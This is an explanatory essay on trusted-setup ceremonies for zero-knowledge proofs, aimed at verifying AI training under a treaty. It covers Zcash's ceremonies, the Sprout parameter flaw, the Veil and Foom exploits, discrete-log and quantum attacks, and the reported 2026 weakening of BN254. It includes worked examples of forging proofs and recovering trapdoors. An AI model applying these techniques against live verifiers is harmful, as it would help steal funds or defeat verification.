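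On the first evening, Peck's phone began playing audio from the participants' group call, which she had not joined. Forensic examiners had found no explanation by the time her article appeared. Peck consulted Eran Tromer, a co-inventor of Zcash's cryptography who studies how computers leak secrets through sound. In 2014, he and his colleagues had extracted a laptop's decryption key by recording the machine's noise from ten metres away. Tromer thought it extremely unlikely that an ordinary phone several feet from the offline computer could have captured anything useful.

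### What the critics said

Zcash kept the date, the participants and the software secret until the ceremony was over. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, told Peck that nothing except the participants' own secrets should need hiding, and that if the organisers thought otherwise, something was wrong. The secrecy made it harder for an attacker to prepare. But according to IEEE Spectrum, it also meant that only a handful of people inside the company could examine the software beforehand. CoinDesk (2017) reported that many people thought six participants were too few.

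The most damaging criticism came from Todd, one of the participants. In *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, a talk he gave after the ceremony, he pointed out that all six people had run the same software. They started their computers from a DVD that held a complete operating system, including hundreds of megabytes of ready-made programs that nobody could realistically inspect. The organisers had also used a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) released only the day before. Their build instructions specified the latest stable version of the compiler instead of a particular one, so people who later tried to rebuild the software could not get an identical result.

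An air gap does not help much against this problem, because malicious software would not have needed to send the six secrets anywhere. It could have generated numbers that looked random but that its author could predict and use to compute the trapdoor. Even if all six participants had been honest and destroyed their computers, the attack would have worked and every public check would still have passed. Todd complained that he did not know what his own computer had done, and he doubted that anyone else did, though he did not allege that such an attack had happened. Wang and colleagues note that NCC Group audited the protocol's code, but Todd's objection also covered the operating system and compiler that the code relied on.

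The one-honest-participant guarantee therefore also requires that the honest person's machine generated an unpredictable secret. If six people use the same program, a flaw in it can make all six secrets predictable, however little they trust one another.

### From six participants to 141,416

Zcash's next ceremony used the open protocol of 2017. Phase one, called Powers of Tau, was under way by November 2017 and received 87 contributions. Phase two received 91. The two phases produced the parameters for Sapling, an upgrade that replaced Sprout's proof system with Groth16.

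Participants in phase one chose their own precautions, some of them unusual. CoinDesk's *Latest Zcash Ceremony Used Chernobyl Waste* (2018) described how Miller and another developer, Ryan Pierce, generated random numbers using radiation from a piece of graphite from the Chernobyl reactor. Todd was unimpressed, as he had produced the randomness for his own part in 2016 by mashing keys on a keyboard and felt fairly comfortable with that. An unusual source of randomness protects against a faulty random-number generator, but not against software that doesn't use the numbers or keeps a copy of them.

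The Perpetual Powers of Tau ceremony has been running since 2019. It is meant to serve almost any project, so its sequence contains 2²⁸ powers (about 268 million), and a contribution takes nearly a day on a fast machine. It had 85 contributors by January 2025, according to the *Retrospective* (2025) by PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team that maintains the ceremony. The parameters are all on the curve BN254, and nobody has an efficient way to convert them to another curve.

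Ethereum's KZG ceremony, by contrast, collected 141,416 contributions. It produced a fairly short sequence for an upgrade that let other systems built on Ethereum post data more cheaply. PSE built a web page that guided visitors through the process, did the calculation and disposed of the secret.

The table's figures come from a survey by Wang and colleagues, except for the Perpetual Powers of Tau count, which comes from PSE. Data and time are per participant. DeGate, a cryptocurrency exchange, ran the most demanding ceremony in the survey.

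| Ceremony | Contributions | Curve | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash Sprout (2016) | 6 | BN254 | 7 GB | 2 days |
| Zcash Sapling, phase one | 87 | BLS12-381 | 1.1 GB | 2.5 hours |
| Zcash Sapling, phase two | 91 | BLS12-381 | 741 MB | 40 minutes |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau (since 2019) | 85 | BN254 | 97 GB | 24 hours |
| DeGate, phase two | 5 | BN254 | 370 GB | 14 hours |
| Ethereum KZG | 141,416 | BLS12-381 | 7.21 MB | 3 minutes |

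The times for Sapling and Sprout are not directly comparable. Each participant in Sapling's first phase took 2.5 hours, so 87 people working one after another without a pause would have needed about nine days. Sprout's whole ceremony took two days, and all six participants had to stay until the end.

Ceremonies that require participants to handle a lot of data have attracted few people. Seven entries in the survey required at least 40 GB per participant. None of them drew more than 146 contributions, and several drew fewer than 20. Light ceremonies can also have low turnout. Fractal Cash, a small payment project, required only two minutes and 17.4 MB per participant and got seven contributions. Generating parameters for a circuit as large as a training run would require a data-heavy ceremony, so two governments should expect dozens of capable participants at most, which would be enough in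 principle.

It is also hard to say how much the KZG ceremony gained from its size. One person could contribute more than once under different names, so the 141,416 contributions may have come from fewer people. Anyone who used the web page also relied on whoever wrote it to make their secret random and then delete it. The organisers did address the weakness Todd had identified, by encouraging developers to write their own software for contributing. This led to ten implementations, some in different programming languages, so a bug or back door in one would not have affected someone who used another. Contributors also took randomness from a satellite, a lava lamp, the noise of Sydney and the pattern of pet biscuits scattered across a floor.

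Sixteen of the ceremonies that Wang and colleagues list started phase two from the same parameters, those of the 54th contribution to Perpetual Powers of Tau. If those 54 contributors had all colluded, or had all used the same compromised program, somebody could forge proofs for all 16 projects. A project can protect itself by adding an honest contribution of its own before phase two begins, as the survey recommends.

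Perpetual Powers of Tau has also depended heavily on one team member, who ran it by hand, according to PSE. This kept things quick but caused difficulties when that person left, so the team documented the procedures. PSE no longer actively develops its ceremony tools, but it still keeps the archive and arranges new contributions through a chat channel.

### What outsiders can still check

Wang and colleagues tried to find every powers-of-tau ceremony ever held. They searched Google for "trusted setup ceremony", read through 18 pages of results and used the Internet Archive to recover pages that had disappeared. They found more than 40 ceremonies, and from those they drew up five properties that an ideal one would have:

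- **Available:** it runs long enough for everyone who wants to contribute, and nobody can shut it down by flooding it with traffic.
- **Decentralised:** it does not rely on a central coordinator, who could turn people away or become a target.
- **Open:** anyone interested can take part.
- **Persistent:** its records remain public afterwards, so that people can check or extend them.
- **Transparent:** the organisers publish the exact protocol, the procedures, the data formats and the identities of those involved, in enough detail for someone else to write compatible software.

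No ceremony had all five. Decentralisation was missing most often, because nearly every ceremony used a coordinator. This is less of a problem if people check the coordinator's work.

The gaps in the records are more serious, because they make such checks impossible. In the survey's table, 15 of 39 entries lack a mark showing that all the transcripts are still public. Ten of the 15 carry an unexplained asterisk, so parts of those transcripts may survive. Perpetual Powers of Tau is one of the ten, even though PSE says it maintains an archive of past contributions. For some projects, the final parameters are no longer available either. Many others published too little for anyone to write independent software, so participants had to run whatever program the organisers gave them. These gaps appeared in less than a decade, and an arms-control agreement might last several decades.

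An outsider who has the final parameters but not the transcript can confirm that the powers are consistent, but can't trace them back to a contributor they trust. Outsiders also need evidence of who made which contribution. In 2016 the Electric Coin Company chained all the messages with hashes and posted the result on Twitter and the Internet Archive. It also put a timestamp in the Bitcoin blockchain so that nobody could replace the messages unnoticed.

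Even a complete transcript is no evidence that anyone deleted a secret or refused to collude. Wilcox acknowledged that all six participants in his own ceremony could have staged it like a magic trick, video footage included, while copying and combining their secrets. He had chosen people he personally trusted not to do so, and he accepted that readers who did not know them might want other safeguards.

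The lack of any known abuse is only weak evidence that participants were honest. Zcash hides the amounts in private transactions, so a forger could create coins without anyone noticing. Wilcox therefore proposed a feature that would let the public measure the total number of coins in circulation, which would reveal large-scale counterfeiting whatever the cause. Proofs about AI training have no such built-in total, so a verifying state would need an independent measurement, such as electricity use, to notice that a valid-looking proof was false.

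### The flaw in Sprout's parameters

Sprout's parameters turned out to be unsafe because of a mistake in the proof system, not because of anything the six participants did. The Zcash cryptographer Ariel Gabizon found the mistake on 1 March 2018. Zcash had taken the system, a variant of an earlier one called Pinocchio, from a 2014 paper. *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon 2019) explains that the 2014 paper's instructions put extra elements into the parameters that the original Pinocchio had left out. The system did not need these elements, and a cheat could use them to turn a valid proof of one statement into a proof of another.

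Some values in a circuit are public, such as the declared result, and others are known only to the prover. For each private value, the parameters contain an element g^p and a companion, g^(mp), where m is a secret multiplier. The prover combines the elements into one point, π₀, and the companions in the same way into another, π₁. The verifier uses a pairing to check that the exponent of π₁ is m times that of π₀. A prover who does not know m can pass this check only by building π₀ from elements that have companions.

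That check is supposed to stop the prover from altering the public values. The verifier adds those values afterwards and tests the total. The elements it uses to add them should have no companions, but the 2014 paper gave them companions too.

An example with small numbers and visible exponents shows the effect. Let m be 3. Suppose the element for the public value is g^6 and its surplus companion is g^18. Suppose also that the element for the private value is g^10 and its companion is g^30. An honest prover has a public value of 2 and a private value of 4.

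| Step | Honest proof (public value 2) | Altered proof (public value 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of π₀ | 4 × 10 = 40 | 40 − 3 × 6 = 22 |
| Exponent of π₁ | 4 × 30 = 120 | 120 − 3 × 18 = 66 |
| Companion check | 3 × 40 = 120 | 3 × 22 = 66 |
| Verifier adds the public value | 40 + 2 × 6 = 52 | 22 + 5 × 6 = 52 |

The cheat changes the public value from 2 to 5 by subtracting in advance the extra 18 that the verifier will add. The total is 52 in both cases, so the remaining checks also pass. Without g^18, the cheat could still change π₀ but could not adjust π₁ to match. A cheat who has g^18 doesn't need the trapdoor or the multiplier, only one genuine proof, which any Zcash user could make.

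The attack would have worked even if every participant in the ceremony had destroyed their secret, because the participants had followed instructions to compute and publish the elements it required. The public transcript, which outsiders use to check the ceremony, therefore contained what they needed to forge proofs.

### A secret repair

Gabizon told three people: his fellow cryptographer Sean Bowe, Wilcox, and Wilcox's brother Nathan, the company's chief technology officer. They could not withdraw elements that someone might already have downloaded, so the only real remedy was to replace the parameters and the proof system. The Sapling upgrade was already going to do both, so the four decided to wait for it and tell no one else.

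In the meantime they took the transcript offline. The company later admitted that it "adopted and maintained a cover story" of accidental deletion (quoted in Sophos, 2019). Sapling removed the vulnerability when it went live on 28 October 2018, according to the company's announcement, *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019). Even Zcash's director of security learned of the problem only after Sapling went live.

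Other projects had reused Sprout's parameters. Zcash warned two of them, Horizen and Komodo, on 13 November and disclosed the vulnerability publicly on 5 February 2019, as Hackett (2019) reported in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency*. Bitcoin Private, a smaller currency, had received no warning and was apparently still vulnerable on the day of the public disclosure. Bowe said Zcash had seen no responsible way to tell Bitcoin Private's developers in advance.

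After Sapling went live, the company restored the transcript from the write-once DVDs that the participants had kept. Wilcox had wanted the discs as evidence of any attack, but they also served as a backup. *Transcript from Sprout MPC Restored* explains that people can again use the transcript to verify the original parameters.

Zcash kept the flaw secret because an early announcement would have told every capable attacker how to create unlimited coins, at a time when the currency was worth more than $1 billion. But for eight months its users relied on parameters that four insiders knew were broken. MIT Technology Review called it shocking that so few employees had known and had kept the secret for so long. The problem would be worse for rival states. If the proving state's experts found such a flaw first, they could forge proofs until the verifying state learned of it. An agreement would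 need rules about who must report a flaw, how quickly, and who pays for new parameters.

The Zcash company does not believe anybody exploited the flaw. Few people understood the cryptography well enough, and the company saw no suspicious changes in the total held in private accounts. It conceded to Hackett that it could not be certain. It is also uncertain whether anybody exploited a separate counterfeiting bug in a newer part of Zcash, which developers fixed on 1 June 2026, according to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*.

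Sophos reports that Miller, who had been one of the six, thought Zcash had been lucky, because the risk would have been much greater if it had distributed the transcript more widely. The flawed instructions had been public since 2014, but nobody is known to have noticed the flaw for about four years. Publishing a transcript is still the right policy, because without one nobody can check the chain of contributions. But before the ceremony starts, cryptographers need to examine the exact list of elements and prove that they are safe to reveal. Gabizon proved this for the 2014 system with the surplus elements removed, provided the circuit meets an extra condition.

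### Services that never ran phase two

In February 2026, two services that used Groth16 lost control of their funds through a much simpler mistake. They had left out the second phase of their setup. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* gives a technical account.

Until somebody contributes to phase two, the secret δ stays at 1 and anyone can forge proofs. The popular software package snarkjs writes the matching point, g, as a placeholder into the verification key, the small part of the parameters that a verifier uses. The first contribution is supposed to replace it, but a developer who forgets to contribute can still export the key and use it. Honest proofs still pass with this key, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem.

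zkSecurity demonstrated the forgery with a circuit that asks for two numbers whose product is a given value. Their short script forged an accepted proof for 999 without using any factors at all.

Veil, a private payment service, let users deposit 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency) and withdraw it later with a proof that they had made a deposit. An attacker forged 29 such proofs in a single transaction and took the entire balance of 2.9 ether, worth about $5,000. In *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* (May 2026), zkSecurity called this the first known malicious attack on a live service of this kind.

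Foom, a lottery with much more money at stake, had the same defect. Within days of the attack on Veil, a member of zkSecurity's team removed more than 99.9 percent of the tokens from Foom's contract on one network to keep them from thieves, and another well-meaning hacker did the same on a second network. The tokens they removed were worth about $1.4 million in total.

Unlike the Sprout flaw, this mistake was easy for anyone to see, because two entries in the published verification key were identical when they should have differed. Another security firm, Dedaub, later scanned many blockchains for the same pattern and found a few more affected verifiers, but none held significant value or had much recent activity.

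Borrowing a phase one with a hundred honest participants would not have made Veil and Foom any safer. A state that receives a proof should therefore check the verification key it is actually using against the end of the transcript. Professional audits do not always cover this step. zkSecurity acknowledged that its clients often left deployment out of the work they commissioned, and said it would now insist on reviewing it.

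## Can the secret be computed from the published parameters?

In principle, the secret τ can be computed from the published parameters. A ceremony publishes a sequence that begins with g^τ, and only one exponent smaller than the size of the group gives that point. Finding that exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone who solves it for g^τ has the trapdoor, even if every participant was honest and every copy of the secrets was destroyed.

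In the example modulo 101, Carol's final sequence begins with g^19. An outsider who works out the 19 can forge proofs without learning 5, 8 or 3, the secrets that Alice, Bob and Carol destroyed. A fourth participant with the secret 7 would change the trapdoor from 19 to 32, but finding 32 from g^32 is no harder than finding 19 from g^19. Extra participants make collusion less likely, but they don't make the trapdoor harder to compute, so the 141,416 contributions to Ethereum's KZG ceremony gave no more protection against this attack than one contribution would have.

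With Groth16, an attacker can compute either δ, which exposes one circuit, or τ, α and β together, which expose every circuit that shares the same phase one.

### How long a search takes

An attacker who sees the value of g^19 can find the exponent without trying all 100 possibilities. They list g^0 to g^9, then repeatedly divide the value by g^10 until the result is in the list. Here one division gives g^9, so the exponent is 10 + 9 = 19. With 100 possible exponents, this method takes at most about 20 steps, and in general the number of steps grows with the square root of the group's size.

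BN254's group has about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so a square-root search takes about 2¹²⁷ steps. Cryptographers call this roughly 128 bits of security, and each bit fewer halves the attacker's work. For well-chosen curves without an efficient pairing, nobody has published a substantially faster method for ordinary computers.

### A shortcut through the pairing

Pairing-friendly curves have an extra weakness. The pairing that lets a verifier check proofs also lets an attacker move the problem somewhere else, because

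e(g^τ, g) = e(g, g)^τ.

The exponent is still τ, but the pairing's output belongs to a finite field, a number system with both addition and multiplication. Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone described this transfer from curve to field in 1991. It helps the attacker because field elements can be broken into small factors, and nobody knows a useful way to do that with points on these curves.

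An example with ordinary numbers modulo 101 shows why factors matter. Every nonzero number there is a power of 2, and the attacker wants to find the exponent, called the number's logarithm. Since 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 27, which is 3³, three times the logarithm of 3 must equal 7, up to a multiple of 100. The logarithm of 3 is therefore 69. The attacker can then find the logarithm of 12 without a search, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 and the logarithms of its factors add up to 1 + 1 + 69 = 71. The number field sieve works this way on a huge scale. It collects many such relations, solves them together for the logarithms of all the small factors, and then breaks the target into those factors.

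BN254's pairing maps into a field with about 2³⁰⁴⁸ elements, which cryptographers once thought large enough for 128 bits of security. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster variant of the sieve for fields of this type. It exploits the way the field is built in layers (its degree, 12, is not prime), and the speedup is larger when the underlying prime follows a simple formula, as BN254's does. Barbulescu and Sylvain Duquesne then estimated BN254's security at about 100 bits. The pairing of BLS12-381, a curve Bowe designed for Zcash, maps into a larger field of about 2⁴⁵⁷² elements. Published estimates of its security ranged from about 117 to 126 bits.

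Most of the sieve's computation depends on the field, not on the particular logarithm. David Adrian and colleagues showed this in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), using a 512-bit prime that many web servers shared. After a week of preparation, they could find any logarithm for that prime in about a minute. They judged that a nation state could plausibly do the same preparation for a 1024-bit prime. A state that completed the preparation for BN254 could likewise recover the trapdoor from any later ceremony on the curve with little extra computation, so replacing the parameters every month would not stop it.

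### What the other powers give away

The square-root search uses only g^τ. In 2006 Jung Hee Cheon showed that the higher powers help an attacker too.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol had built five powers. The fifth would hide 19⁵, which is 84 modulo 101. Only 20 numbers from 1 to 100 are fifth powers modulo 101, so the attacker needs at most 20 guesses to identify 84. Exactly five numbers have 84 as their fifth power: 19, 37, 78, 81 and 88. The attacker raises g to each of them and checks which result matches the published g^τ. This takes at most 25 guesses in total, compared with up to 100 for simple guessing. It works because 5 divides 100, which is one less than the size of the group.

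For a group of size r and a published power d that divides r − 1, Cheon's attack takes about

√(r/d) + √d

steps. On BN254, 2²⁸ divides r − 1. The people who chose the curve wanted this, because it lets provers use a fast method of multiplying polynomials. With 2²⁸ powers published, as in Perpetual Powers of Tau, the attacker can take d = 2²⁸. The number τ^d then has only about 2²²⁶ possible values, so a square-root search finds it in about 2¹¹³ steps. About 2²⁸ candidates for τ remain, and sorting through those takes only another 2¹⁴ steps. The loss is about 14 bits, from 127 to 113.

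This hardly matters on BN254, where the sieve already takes less work. It matters more on BLS12-381, where 2²⁸ powers would bring security below the published estimates for the sieve. The group there is about the same size and has the same convenient divisibility, so security would also fall to about 113 bits. The comparison is rough because the two attacks take different kinds of steps. But a ceremony large enough for proofs about training would be somewhat less secure than a small one, since each doubling of the number of powers removes another half a bit of security where the divisibility allows.

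### A quantum computer would need to succeed only once

None of these attacks is practical given the published estimates. A large enough quantum computer could compute the secret without them by running Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, which finds discrete logarithms efficiently on any of these curves.

Shor's algorithm looks for a repeating pattern. Anyone can use the published parameters to compute

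f(a, b) = g^a · (g^τ)^b.

If τ is 19, f(a, b) equals g^(a+19b), so the value stays the same when a rises by 19 and b falls by 1. A quantum computer applies f to a superposition of all pairs (a, b). The quantum Fourier transform then turns this repeating pattern into a pair of numbers of the form (c, 19c), which the attacker can measure. If the result is 5 and 95, dividing 95 by 5 gives the trapdoor, 19.

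An attacker who has recovered τ no longer needs the quantum computer. An ordinary computer can then forge a KZG proof in a fraction of a second, and the same τ works for every later proof under those parameters. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) distinguish such "on-setup" attacks from the theft of individual keys and point out that a quantum computer could produce reusable exploits that run on classical machines, a risk that Bitcoin does not have.

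Babbush and colleagues, researchers at Google, the Ethereum Foundation, Stanford and Berkeley, also cut the estimated size of the machine. They give two versions of the calculation for secp256k1, the curve behind Bitcoin's signatures. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made of many unreliable physical ones, and a Toffoli gate is a basic operation that takes many resources to protect from errors. They estimate that either version would run in minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical superconducting qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. BN254 uses numbers of almost the same length as secp256k1, so it should need a machine of similar size. BLS12-381 uses longer ones and should need a somewhat larger machine.

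The parameters for a treaty would stay public for years, whereas a Bitcoin thief may have only the time before a transaction is recorded. Slower quantum computers with fewer qubits are therefore just as worrying for a treaty as faster ones. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from the company Oratomic, estimates that a computer built from 26,000 neutral atoms could find logarithms on the standard curve P-256 in a few days, under what it calls plausible assumptions. It also puts the most advanced processors of the time at a few hundred physical qubits at most, far fewer than the attack needs.

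Outsiders may find it harder to follow how fast the gap closes. Babbush and colleagues withheld their quantum circuits and argued that researchers should stop publishing the details of improved attacks.

### The warning about BN254

In December 2026 the concern shifted to ordinary computers. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency cited both quantum computing and recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

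Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting software will not remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They said the US post-quantum standards are not affected but didn't name any system that is.

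On 6 December, Ethereum Foundation researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso published a more specific security warning. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) quotes it: "BN254 should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers." They advised people to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments and relies on BN254 proofs. Its four pools held about $444 million, and nobody can change its contracts to use another curve. Drake said a single forged proof could drain Tornado Cash and that well-resourced adversaries could carry out an attack.

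Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, put BN254's remaining security at about 78 bits. The table shows how much difference that would make for an attacker with an imaginary machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

| Attack on BN254 | Steps | Time on the imaginary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root search | 2¹²⁷ | 5 trillion years |
| Cheon's attack with 2²⁸ powers | 2¹¹³ | 330 million years |
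| Number field sieve after 2016 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| Buterin's figure | 2⁷⁸ | 3.5 days |

The fastest supercomputers do about 10¹⁸ simple calculations per second, but one step of an attack can take many calculations, and a sieve must also move huge amounts of data between machines. At 78 bits, a government willing to spend a lot of money could probably compute the trapdoor, but a hobbyist could not.

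Buterin also doubts the security of BLS12-381, the curve Ethereum's validators use for their signatures. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, quotes his new assessment that the curve is "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". Halvorsen describes Buterin's evidence as unverified whisper networks, and no published calculation supports his assessment.

Others see less reason for alarm. Three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, and British officials said there was no immediate threat. Nine Bitcoin developers said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack but had no inside information. CoinLab found no report of an actual attack on BN254.

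The official reassurances are of limited use for a treaty. An attack that takes a government a year of supercomputer time is neither immediate nor widespread, but it needs to work only once, on one set of parameters. The lack of a demonstration is better evidence that the parameters are safe. Someone who had recovered a trapdoor could show it by publishing a valid proof of an absurd statement, without revealing how they found the trapdoor. A thief could have emptied Tornado Cash. Nobody appears to have done either, which suggests that few people have the attack yet, if it exists. However, an intelligence service that had it would have good reason to do neither.

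The warnings also suggest that the weakness lies in the pairing. Drake and Sanso said that ordinary Ethereum wallets, which use secp256k1, needed no action. That curve's group is about as large as BN254's, but it has no efficient pairing. If somebody had found a much faster attack on elliptic curves in general, the wallets should be in similar danger. An improved attack through the pairing would explain the difference, and also why BLS12-381, with its larger field, might be weakened less badly. However, Prince's advice to distrust all elliptic curves suggests a general attack, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the details.

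### If one state has an attack that the other doesn't know about

Mathematical attacks can stay secret for a long time. IBM's cipher designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a general method for breaking ciphers, by 1974 and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academic cryptographers published the method in 1990.

The December discoveries have created a similar imbalance. US officials know what the two companies found, and other governments may not. If the United States were the proving state and its proofs used a pairing-friendly curve, its rival could contribute to the ceremony, destroy its own secret and check the whole transcript, and still not know whether American officials could compute τ. The United States would have the same suspicion about its rival, since American labs, as Anthropic notes in its statement, are not the only ones doing research.

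A state can't show that it lacks an attack, but it can show that it has one. Babbush and colleagues did something similar when they published a zero-knowledge proof that their quantum circuits existed. A proving state that could forge proofs would gain nothing by announcing it. A verifying state with an attack would want to stop relying on the curve, but asking for a replacement would hint that it had one.

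### Which proofs survive a break

A proof made after the break is no evidence for its claim, because a forger could have made the same one. The claim may still be true, but the verifying state needs some other reason to believe it.

A proof from before the break keeps its value if the verifier knows that it existed then. For example, Babbush and colleagues made their proof with SP1, a software package that runs Groth16 on BN254. Someone who saw the proof in spring 2026 has to believe only that nobody at Google could break BN254 at that time. The same proof would be much less convincing if it had first appeared after the December warning.

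The verifying state can record when it receives each proof, but its allies would need evidence beyond those records. The two states could publish a hash of each proof, together with the statement and the verification key, in many places on the day they exchange it. They should not rely on a timestamp signed with an elliptic-curve signature, because an attack on elliptic curves in general might also let somebody forge the timestamp.

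Deciding when the break happened is harder, because the relevant date is when the proving state could first compute the trapdoor, which may be years before anyone issues a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI say they found the weaknesses in recent months, but they are not publishing exact timelines. A cautious verifier would have to choose a cut-off well before December 2026, and would still be guessing about discoveries made elsewhere.

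A broken curve undermines old commitments more than old proofs. Suppose a state publishes a KZG commitment to its training log in January, the curve breaks in June, and an inspector asks about one entry in July. The state can now open the commitment to any value it likes, so the January date no longer shows that the entry is unchanged. Answers it gave before June remain reliable. The state should therefore publish an ordinary hash of the log alongside the commitment. The hash would still bind the state to the original log after the curve broke, and the state could answer questions about that log with a different proof system.

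The proving state's secrets are in less danger, because Groth16 proofs made with well-formed parameters hide the private data even from someone with unlimited computing power. These proofs therefore do not carry the same risk as encrypted messages, which the NSA warns adversaries are already collecting to read once they can break the encryption.

### Choosing a curve and preparing to replace it

A treaty that used powers of tau would have no reason to choose BN254 now, even though many existing tools and the largest public phase one depend on it. BLS12-381 has a larger security margin against known attacks, but Buterin's doubts make it a poor choice for an agreement meant to last decades.

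The states could choose a pairing-friendly curve with a much larger field and group. The larger field would slow the sieve, and the larger group would make up for the bits lost to Cheon's attack, but proofs would take longer to make and check. A larger curve would give less protection against unpublished attacks, because its designers can't calculate how much larger it has to be. It would delay an attack using Shor's algorithm only a little, because the size of the quantum computer needed grows modestly with the length of the numbers.

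Replacing a broken curve later would mean a new ceremony, because the old parameters can't be converted. The states would also have to rewrite their software and agree on new verification keys. Setting a date for a change like this can be difficult even for a single project such as Ethereum. *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Buterin said work on post-quantum consensus had sped up, but he gave no date for it.

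Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the ability to switch algorithms is now a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. Under a treaty, the states would have to agree on the switch beforehand. One useful rule would let either state demand a replacement without giving a reason, so it could act on a secret discovery without revealing it. A state might abuse the rule to interrupt verification, so the agreement would also need a backup that both sides could use immediately.

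A second set of parameters on another pairing-friendly curve would be a weak backup, since one new attack could break both. The states could instead require two proofs of each important claim, one using powers of tau and one using hash functions, so that a forger would have to break two proof systems based on unrelated mathematics. But the hash-based proof needs no trapdoor, and if the states can produce one for every important claim, they may not need the other proof or its ceremony.

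## Do proofs about AI training need a ceremony at all?

Several systems that prove facts about large AI models work without a ceremony. Whether a system needs one usually depends on its polynomial commitment, the component that holds the prover to polynomials the verifier can't see. The KZG commitment needs a ceremony and gives very short proofs, but designers can often replace it with a commitment that has no trapdoor.

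### Where the trapdoor enters a proof

Many proofs about AI rely on sumcheck, a procedure from 1992 that lets a verifier check the total of a huge table without adding it up itself. It suits neural networks because most of their computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum.

Suppose a table has four entries, the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy when x and y are each 0 or 1. The entries are 1, 1, 3 and 6, and the prover claims they add up to 11.

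1. The prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 2 + 7x. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 9, which add up to 11 as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. There 2 + 7x equals 37, which becomes the new claim.
3. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 11 + 15y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 26, which add up to 37.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 4, where 11 + 15y equals 71. The only remaining question is whether g(5, 4) is really 71.

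A prover who lies about the total has to send a wrong polynomial in some round, and in a large field a wrong polynomial almost never matches the right one at a random point. A table with a trillion entries needs only 40 rounds.

None of these steps uses a secret. But g encodes the prover's private data, so the verifier can't on its own work out g(5, 4). The prover has to commit to g at the start and then prove this one value. With KZG, that requires powers of tau and therefore a ceremony.

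Pedersen commitments don't need a ceremony. The two sides hash public text into a list of curve points g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, and the prover commits to the numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ by publishing g₁^a₁ · g₂^a₂ · g₃^a₃. To open this to different numbers, the prover would have to find a relation between the points, which is as hard as computing discrete logarithms. These commitments have no toxic waste, but a quantum computer or an attack on the curve would break them.

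Hash-based commitments do not use curves. The prover hashes its values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the Merkle root, is left. To reveal one value out of a billion, the prover shows the value and the 30 neighbouring hashes that connect it to the root.

A Merkle tree can hold any list of numbers, so the prover must also show that the values in it come from a polynomial of limited degree. A widely used test called FRI does this by repeatedly folding the polynomial in half. In f(x) = 3 + 5x + 2x² + 4x³, for example, the even powers give 3 + 2y and the odd powers give 5 + 4y, where y = x². The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the prover combines the halves into 3 + 2y + 10(5 + 4y), which is 53 + 42y.

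The verifier can check the fold from two values of f, here f(2) = 53 and f(−2) = −31. Half their sum is 11 and a quarter of their difference is 21, so the folded polynomial should equal 11 + 10 × 21 = 221 at y = 4. It does, since 53 + 42 × 4 = 221. Enough folds leave only a constant. A list that is far from any such polynomial fails many of these spot checks, so a few dozen random checks expose it. Each spot check needs new Merkle paths in every round, which makes hash-based proofs much longer than KZG proofs.

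### Which systems need one

The table sorts the main systems. The figures for ezkl, ZKML, zkLLM and VeriLoRA come from a comparison in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026). The other figures come from Liang and colleagues, who built zkLLMPoT.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time | Ceremony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
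| ezkl | A model's output | 250,000 weights | – | Yes (KZG) |
| ZKML | A model's output | 81 million | about 1 hour | Yes, if used with KZG |
| zkLLM | A model's output | 13 billion | under 15 minutes | No (Pedersen) |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score | 13 billion | 131 seconds | No (Pedersen) |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | about 250 seconds | Depends on the commitment |
| Kaizen | Each training iteration | 10 million | 882 seconds | Depends on the commitment |

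ezkl and ZKML both translate a model into circuits for halo2, a proof library that works with KZG or with a commitment that has no trapdoor. VeriLoRA and Kaizen use sumcheck, which does not tie them to KZG.

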